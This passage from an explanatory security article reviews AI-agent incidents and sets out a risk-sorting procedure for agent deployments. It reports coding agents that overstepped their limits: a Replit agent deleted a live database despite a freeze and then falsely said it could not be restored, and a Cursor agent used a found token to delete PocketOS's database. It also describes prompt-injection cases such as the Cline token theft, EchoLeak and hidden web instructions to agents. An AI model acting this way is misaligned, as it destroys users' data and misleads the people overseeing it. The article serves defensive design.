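How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Prompt injection was therefore probably the first step, though nobody has proved it.

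Most of Cline's repairs changed the design. The company removed the agent and stopped jobs with publishing credentials from using the cache. It also replaced the long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow and version of the code. Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and be unable to run commands. If Cline keeps to that, the changes eliminate this class of risk for this route, because the text of an issue can no longer lead to the publishing credentials, however the model interprets it.

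Cline changed its checks as well. Staff must now test that a revoked credential no longer works, instead of relying on a dashboard.

A worst-case calculation based only on the agent's listed permissions would have missed this attack. The calculation also has to include anything the agent can write that a more powerful program later reads. For example, if the shop's assistant could save files in a folder that the accounting software loads every night, the shop would have to count whatever the accounting software can do.

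### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

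The freeze depended on the model obeying it, because the agent could still change live data and nothing else would have stopped the deletion. Stating the agent's limits in the prompt worked for Claude Code in the benchmark described earlier, but here a different agent, working on a real project, broke explicit instructions.

The agent then output a message that Lemkin couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. It also generated an explanation that it had "panicked". Both statements came after the deletion, and the first was false, so the second is poor evidence of what caused it.

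Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the change was meant "to prevent this categorically" (The Stack, 2025). Replit also improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. For an agent working in development, the separation prevents this kind of failure because the agent has no connection to live data, even though the model may be just as likely to ignore an instruction as before.

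If the shop wants to suspend refunds during an audit, it should likewise switch off the refund tool in the harness instead of adding a sentence to the prompt.

Replit's repair protected only Replit's customers. Nine months later, a different coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to handle reservations and payments. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and records a 30-hour outage.

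In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command that nobody had asked for. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company hadn't made clear which one to choose.

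Railway relied on the token to authorise the command. The token was genuine, so the check passed, but the token couldn't show whether anyone at PocketOS wanted the database deleted. Railway had a safeguard against mistakes that gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. It covered deletions made through the website but not commands sent by software, like the agent's.

Accounts of the damage differ. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had also deleted all the backups stored at the same level as the database. The OECD's AI-generated summary lists significant data loss. Abdelwahab says the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. The recovery probably explains the difference, since Crane wrote the day after the deletion.

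Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could now also undo deletions made by software, for up to 48 hours. This design change prevents instant, permanent deletions on Railway, whether an agent, a script or a person causes them. Abdelwahab says the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is true of the permanent deletion. But an agent that found another account-wide token would still have far more access than its task required, and an undo period doesn't help if the agent discloses data. Reducing that access and the risk of disclosure requires narrower tokens, and Railway said it would reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

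Monitoring could have done little for PocketOS, which lost its database within seconds. Fogel recommends monitoring that works as fast as agents do, but to contain attacks that unfold over minutes or hours. Monitoring could do more about the shop's refunds, because the hourly cap slows the losses.

### An Instagram tool that lacked one check

A simple check would have prevented the largest of these incidents. Meta's High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts, could send a password reset link to an email address the user supplied. The Decoder reports that the system never checked whether the address belonged to the account. Attackers could supply their own address and use the link to take over someone else's account.

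Hackread's *Instagram Recovery Tool Bug Exposed 20,225 Accounts to Password Reset Abuse* (2026) dates the incident to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. Meta confirmed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that outsiders had exploited the tool, and said it had secured the affected accounts.

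News reports described hackers tricking Meta's support chatbot, but according to Hackread, Meta says the tool worked as designed and a bug in a separate piece of code caused the failure. If so, an injection filter would probably have found nothing suspicious, because the tool was meant to help people reset their passwords. A web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse.

The missing check compares one value with another already on file, so ordinary software can apply it as a fixed rule before any reset link goes out. However, it would turn away users locked out because they had lost access to their old email address. Validation would have been enough only for users who could still use the address on file, and the others would need another way to prove who they are.

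One fixed control, multi-factor login, apparently did hold. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method failed on accounts that used it. The attackers had little reason to understate what they could do, so the claim is believable.

Meta released an emergency patch, but the public accounts don't describe what it changed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after the company declared the flaw fixed. Adding the comparison would prevent this class of flaw only if every route to a password reset went through it. Since the bug was in a separate piece of code, Meta would have had to check the other routes as well.

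### Attempts in the wild

The Cline incident is the only one of these in which a real attacker probably used prompt injection, but attackers are trying it elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These websites are good evidence that someone wants to steal money through agents, but they don't establish that any agent has paid. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

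Demonstrations are more common than confirmed attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. Their methods ranged from an attack on Anthropic's browser extension to poisoned memory. These demonstrations are much better evidence of how easily specialists can find flaws than of how often criminals use them.

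Estimating how often attackers target deployed agents requires counting both failed and successful attempts across a known number of messages. The shop's figure of ten attacks in 10,000 messages is an assumption, and the shop should replace it with a count from its own log.

### What the cases share

In all six incidents, the system's permissions allowed a damaging step that its task didn't require. Copilot's answers didn't need to load images through services that forward requests. Cline's agent could sort issues without running commands, and neither coding agent needed the power to delete a live database. Meta's tool didn't need to send a reset link to an address that wasn't connected to the account.

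In five of the six incidents, the company had a deterministic control, but it could be bypassed through a forwarding service, a shared cache, a software command without an undo period, or a separate piece of code. Only Replit relied entirely on an instruction to the model for protection. A company that redesigns its system therefore still has to trace every route to a consequential action.

Published incidents are a biased sample, because companies seldom report the attacks they block. Microsoft's classifier may have stopped many cruder email attacks before Aim Labs got past it. Researchers also have reasons to publicise their successes. Ravia's report, for example, recommends protective software that Aim Labs developed in response to the flaw.

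Some successful attacks are probably missing too. In EchoLeak, the email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Accidents can also go unreported if a company restores its data before customers notice.

The sample therefore can't show how often filters fail compared with redesigns. Even a count of every published failure would leave out systems where the same controls worked.

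## How are the risks of a whole system sorted, step by step?

To avoid missing a route to a consequential action, a company can work through its system in a fixed order. For its assistant, the shop would:

1. List every input and everyone who can write to it.
2. List every action the system can take and all the data it can reach.
3. Write down each risk as a source, a path and a harm.
4. Ask whether a rule check meets all five conditions for relying on validation alone. If it does, rely on the rule.
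5. If it doesn't, assume that every filter has failed and calculate the worst-case loss.
6. If the shop can't tolerate that loss, redesign the system and calculate the loss again.
7. Check whether the remaining risk meets the six conditions for acceptance, including a named owner.
8. If it doesn't, and no further redesign would help, remove the function.

The procedure has no separate step for classifier filters. They are worth adding against many of these risks, but a filter can be the main control only where the shop could tolerate the loss if the filter missed something.

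### Who can write to what

*Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes a company agent that reads support tickets, queries a database and sends email. Companies usually review such an agent one tool at a time, and each tool has an owner, but often nobody is responsible for the chain between the tools. Through that chain, a customer's words in a ticket can influence what the agent looks up and where it sends the answer. In this example, outsiders can write to the tickets, the document store and some fields of the database.

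The shop's list of inputs includes two features it is considering, a memory and a parcel-tracking tool from another company:

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone with an email address |
| Attachments | The sender, or whoever made a file that the sender forwards |
| Delivery note in the order record | Whoever placed the order |
| Order number, date and total | The shop's software |
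| Instructions and refund policy | The shop's staff |
| Parcel-tracking result (planned) | The tracking company, or anyone who takes over its software |
| Memory notes (planned) | The assistant, after reading any of the above |

The list of actions should come from the permissions of the assistant's accounts, not from the tools described in its prompt. Stevens's agent is meant to use a read-only database tool, but the same server also offers one that can change data. Stevens blocks that tool through the account's permissions, because checks inside the agent's own program restrain only a misled model, not code running in that program, which might use any credential the agent holds.

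The shop can then combine the two lists into risks, each with a source, a path and a harm. One entry might be "A stranger's PDF gets the model to call the refund tool, and the shop pays $200 it doesn't owe." "Prompt injection" would be too vague because it leaves out the harm. If the same PDF could also get the model to email out somebody's order, that is a separate entry because it may need a different control.

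### Filling the gaps with OWASP and ATLAS

Developers who list risks from memory will probably miss some, so they can check their list against public ones. The shop needs two lists that OWASP maintains, one for language-model applications and an agentic one. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security company Invicti, the first covers models used as components and the second covers models that act.

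One entry on the 2026 list, hidden context exposure, covers everything in the prompt that users don't see, including tool descriptions and policy text. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. Suppose the shop's prompt said that refunds under $30 need less evidence. If that leaked, fraudsters would keep their claims just below $30. The shop may not have thought of this risk, and can reduce it by keeping such thresholds in the harness. Another entry covers weaknesses in vector search, which finds documents by similarity of meaning. The shop doesn't use vector search, so it can skip that entry for now.

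*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists as a risk confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. From this entry, the shop would see that its clerks are part of the system too.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more useful for tracing paths. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage from reconnaissance to the final damage. Under "persistence", for example, the shop would ask how an attacker could keep access to the assistant after a restart, and would identify the planned memory as one way. Under "AI attack staging", MITRE notes that attackers can do some preparation offline, where it is difficult to counter.

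ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in research, "demonstrated" as effective in a realistic exercise, and "realized" as used by attackers in a real incident. A merely feasible technique still belongs on the shop's list if it could expose customer records, because the rating doesn't measure how much damage a technique could do. The same update added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration.

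MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. A control at a chokepoint, such as the shop's refund tool, can stop attacks that begin in different ways.

The OWASP rankings don't measure how likely each risk is. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. OWASP gave a vote of practitioners three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to teams' efforts to defend against them. That is plausible, but the number could also be low because few attackers have tried.

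### One category, several controls

A risk's category alone doesn't determine which control it needs. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle customer emails, and one contains a planted instruction, a case of prompt injection. If the model only sorts emails into five queues, and software rejects any answer that isn't one of the five, the worst outcome is an email in the wrong queue, which the shop can accept. If the model can issue refunds, the system needs a redesign. If the attacker wrote the instruction in invisible tag characters, a rule check can remove it, though the same words in plain text would get through.

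Other categories are just as mixed. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as the causes of tool misuse. The shop would handle ambiguity by having the customer choose an order from a list, remove excessive privileges, and separate the models to deal with poisoned inputs. OWASP's improper output handling category covers both a malformed refund request, which a rule can reject, and a reply that makes an email program load an attacker's image.

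A risk's category can also mislead people about where to make the repair. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the Replit database deletion under "rogue agents", which suggests a fault in the model, but Replit's main repair was to separate development databases from live ones.

Chu argues that designers can't work out where to place controls from lists organised by type of attack, and prefers to sort threats by the component they affect. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead maps threats to underlying mechanisms, which helps to explain why the threats recur. But it assigns indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking the same primary mechanism, the failure to separate instructions from data. For the shop, an injected refund still needs a redesign, while a jailbreak that produces a rude reply needs only a filter, because the two cases differ in what the system can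 do and how much harm a failure would do.

OWASP's advice for 2026 is consistent with the procedure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. OWASP also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs (OWASP, 2026).

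### NIST's unfinished overlays

As a more formal aid, NIST is preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a way to adapt those controls to a particular technology or setting. The planned overlays cover generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) records that the project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the terminology changed, so the overlays still apply to ordinary assistants like the shop's.

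In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October, the project page still listed only a concept paper and that outline. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, and NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The shop could borrow some of the controls the outline proposes, which include least privilege, input validation, output filtering and process isolation. But the outline covers predictive systems, such as models that screen job applicants. It also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which a small shop probably doesn't. Even with a finished overlay, the shop would still have to decide which control each risk depends on.

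### Ten risks of the support assistant

The table applies the procedure to the dual-model version of the assistant, with up to eight model calls per message and automatic refunds under the hourly cap. The table also covers the two planned features.

| Risk | Deciding question | Control relied on | Supporting controls | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized attachments | Can a fixed rule measure the input on every route? Yes | Validation: token limit on the assembled prompt | File-size limit, daily cap, staff queue | Up to $0.12 a call; honest customers with long files wait | Finance manager |
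| Malformed refund arguments | Can a programmer define every acceptable value? Yes | Validation: type, range and remaining balance | Log of refused calls | A well-formed refund for a false claim | Finance manager |
| Injected refund requests | Could the shop afford the loss if filters failed? No, at $20,000 a day per address | Redesign: verified customer's orders only, with an hourly cap | Email filter, alerts, clerks for the overflow | $16,000 if staff stop the fraud within four hours | Shop's owner |
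| Access to another customer's order | Does the message prove whose order it is? No | Redesign: login system determines which orders the tool opens | Log of refused lookups | A thief with a customer's login sees that customer's orders | Shop's owner |
| Data leaked through links | Could the shop take the data back? No | Redesign: stored personal data kept from the model that drafts replies | Plain text, link removal, verified recipient | Details from the customer's own message | Shop's owner |
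| Poisoned memory | Could a note affect a payment or another customer? Yes, if it is free text | Removal: no free-text notes | A few fixed fields per customer | A wrong language or contact preference | Head of customer service |
| Compromised tracking tool | Could the supplier's code reach customer records? Yes, unless isolated | Redesign: separate process that receives only a tracking number | Approved version, results from a fixed list | A false delivery status | Operations manager |
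| Wrong policy advice | Can staff make up for a mistake? Usually | Acceptance, after software takes over the policy wording | Daily sample of replies | The wrong paragraph, and a promise to honour | Head of customer service |
| Abusive replies | Would one miss do serious harm? No | Filter on replies, with misses accepted | Complaint count, staff apology | An embarrassing screenshot | Head of customer service |
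| Runaway tool calls | Does anything outside the model stop the loop? Only if the shop adds it | Redesign: eight-call limit in the harness | Timeouts, daily cap | Up to $0.96 a message, or $11,520 a day | Finance manager |

Another business could sort the same risks differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer's chatbot that a user manipulates into writing something embarrassing. A filter meant to keep the chatbot on topic accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so a user can get past it by combining a question about a sofa with an unrelated request. The retailer may accept that risk. In health care or finance, the law may restrict what a chatbot writes about competitors, so an occasional miss could be expensive, and a company might have to use approved replies.

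### Three difficult placements

Limiting the information that a link could carry is a safer defence against leaks than validating links. Software can recognise a link, but the shop would depend on it to catch every form of link that an email program might make clickable, and Microsoft's filter for Copilot missed one.

Restricting lookups to the verified customer isn't enough to protect that customer's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack in which someone tricks a customer into giving a support chatbot a malicious prompt. The chatbot looks up the customer's data and puts it in a link, which sends the data to the attacker when the customer clicks it. Every lookup is authorised because the victim is the verified customer.

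The shop can withhold the stored address and order history from the model that drafts replies. If a reply needs a delivery address, the harness prints it in a fixed block below the model's text. A placeholder within the text would be riskier, because an attacker could get the model to put it inside a link, where the harness would fill in the address. With the fixed block, a link that gets past the filter can carry only what was in the customer's message and attachments.

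Memory is difficult because customers would benefit from it. A rule can check that a language field contains "French", but it can't verify a note saying that a customer "was promised a full refund". Monitoring is a weak defence when an attacker plants a false note and uses it weeks later, because both events can look routine. The shop should therefore store a few fixed preferences and leave out free-text notes. The order database already holds some of the useful information those notes would contain, such as whether a customer's previous teapot arrived broken.

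The assistant can give customers wrong policy advice even when nobody is attacking it. OWASP's list calls this kind of failure misinformation. In OWASP's data, it ranked near the top by incidents and near the bottom in the vote. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that they have 60 days to return a $45 teapot when the limit is 30. The shop can honour the promise and lose at most $45. But if the model misread an ambiguous sentence in the policy, it will probably give everyone who asks the same wrong answer. If 500 customers a day ask about returns and nobody notices for a week, the shop will have made 3,500 wrong promises, worth up to $157,500 at $45 each.

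The shop can accept one such mistake but not thousands. It could have the model choose a paragraph of the policy and let software insert the exact wording. The model may still choose the wrong paragraph, so staff should read a sample of replies every day. If they catch a repeated error within a day, it can cost at most 500 × $45 = $22,500.

Dangerous advice about products is listed as a separate risk. For complaints about damaged items, the shop could send only a fixed reply that tells the customer not to use the item. Some complaints would still reach the drafting model because the assistant had miscategorized them. To remove the drafting function completely, the shop would have to use fixed replies for every category.

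### Adding a web browser

Suppose the shop lets the assistant browse the web to check courier delays and find manufacturers' care instructions. Anyone who can publish a page, an advertisement or a comment can now put text into its prompt. Every address the browser requests can also carry data out. Zenity, a security company that has contributed to ATLAS, warns that agents may follow malicious instructions that seem to fit the task.

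Browsing changes four of the placements:

| Risk | Before | With open browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked through links | The drafting model has little data, and the harness removes links | The browser can send data without any link in a reply, so browsing needs a separate model with no customer data |
| Injected refund requests | An attacker has to email the shop, with 20 tries a day per address | An honest customer's question can lead to an attacker's page, so the limit per sender no longer restricts attackers; the hourly cap still does |
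| Wrong policy advice | Software inserts the shop's own wording | False pages can supply an answer, so the shop has to keep web text out of policy replies |
| Runaway tool calls | Eight calls, at most $0.96 a message | Browsing may need 30 calls, or $3.60 a message and up to $43,200 a day |

The placements for malformed refunds and other customers' orders don't change, because the harness enforces those limits at the tools, wherever the instruction came from. The shop could limit the higher cost by allowing browsing for only 500 messages a day. The maximum daily cost would then be 500 × $3.60 + 11,500 × $0.96 = $12,840.

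A list of approved sites would help only if the assistant cannot fill in forms. In a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hotel's description might include an instruction for a booking agent to put the user's data in the comments field. The data would leave through a site that the agent needs for its task. The shop's browser should therefore only read pages, and the harness should build each web address from the shop's own records.

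The shop can check for courier delays without open browsing. The harness can fetch the courier's page for a known tracking number, and a quarantined model can reduce the page to one status from a fixed list. Staff can collect the care instructions once for each product.

### Sorting a coding agent

A general coding agent reads documentation, installs packages, runs commands and submits changes to a company's software. The list of people who can write its input includes the author of every package it reads and perhaps anyone who can file a bug report. A rule can check a few narrow things, such as whether a package comes from an approved source, but not whether the code inside is safe.

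The patterns that suit the shop's assistant reduce a coding agent's usefulness much more. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strict description of the available functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The main agent never receives the explanations or examples that programmers normally rely on. The success rate of Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent fell by more than half for a similar reason.

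The company will probably let the agent read untrusted text and rely on a sandbox to limit the damage. The agent could work on a temporary machine with a copy of the code, no credentials for live systems and access to only a few outside addresses. In Jing's tests, a sandbox stopped most of the disguised attacks that had got past the other controls.

How much a sandbox reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what the agent needs from outside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no loss when an agent that analyses databases runs its code in a sandbox, but a significant loss when a coding agent may use only trusted documentation and code. A company might therefore let a coding agent read beyond trusted sources for routine work and restrict it to them for security-critical software.

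A sandbox contains the agent's actions but doesn't make the code it writes safe. Instead of sending a harmful web request itself, a hijacked agent can write the request into the program, which then sends it from a customer's computer or the company's servers. The worst case therefore includes whatever that program can do. The company needs tests and human review before release, and should release changes gradually so it can withdraw a bad one. Review is weaker than the shop's refund cap because a reviewer can miss a well-hidden line.

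### Testing each placement

Developers should test a rule check with values on both sides of every limit, sent through every route. On an order for a $45 teapot, a refund of $45 should pass. Refunds of $45.01, minus $40 and "forty" should fail, and so should a second refund of $45. Developers should also send two valid requests at the same moment, since tests that run one at a time won't reveal a timing flaw.

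To test a redesign, they can replace the model with a short script that calls the tools as an attacker with full control would. It requests other customers' orders, writes to outside addresses and asks for refunds as fast as possible. The harness should refuse every call outside its limits, and the total loss should never exceed the calculated maximum. A second script can replace the quarantined model and return hostile answers, to check that no free text reaches the privileged model. Neither test needs a working injection, and the results don't depend on how well the current model resists one.

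The shop needs to test its filters with repeated, adaptive attacks in the kinds of message it handles. MITRE (2026) is developing scripted exercises for this, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Testers can choose which model to run them on, so a company could repeat an exercise when it changes models. MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

For accepted risks, the shop needs to know whether staff would notice the harm. It could add 20 invented frauds to a copy of the refund log and count how many the clerks find. If they find all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the shop should repeat the test.

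Published tests won't help much with memory, because Chu found no benchmark among those surveyed that measures attacks building up across sessions. The shop can write its own test by planting a harmless marker phrase in one customer's conversation and searching later prompts, including other customers', for the phrase. To check that a function has been removed, someone should try to use it, as Cline's staff now do with revoked credentials.

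### When to sort again

Four kinds of change should reopen the sorting:

- A new tool, such as one that sends vouchers, adds actions and may give existing inputs a new route to harm.
- A new data source adds writers, and so can a change to an old source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider injection unlikely in a retailer's internal help pages, provided they don't include product reviews. If someone adds reviews to make the answers more useful, any customer can write to that source.
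- A new model makes earlier measurements of attacks and errors out of date. It may also read things that the old one couldn't. If it understands audio, a voice message becomes another place to hide instructions. The limits in the harness still hold, but the shop should recalculate its costs.
- An incident can reveal a path that nobody had listed. It doesn't have to be the shop's own. SearchLeak, for example, would be a reason for the shop to check its own approved addresses.

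The person making a change should identify which entries it affects, and the risk's owner should approve the new placement before the change goes live. Adding a new courier's address might affect only one row of the table, while allowing open browsing affects four. After an incident at the shop, the affected function should stay off until these steps are finished.
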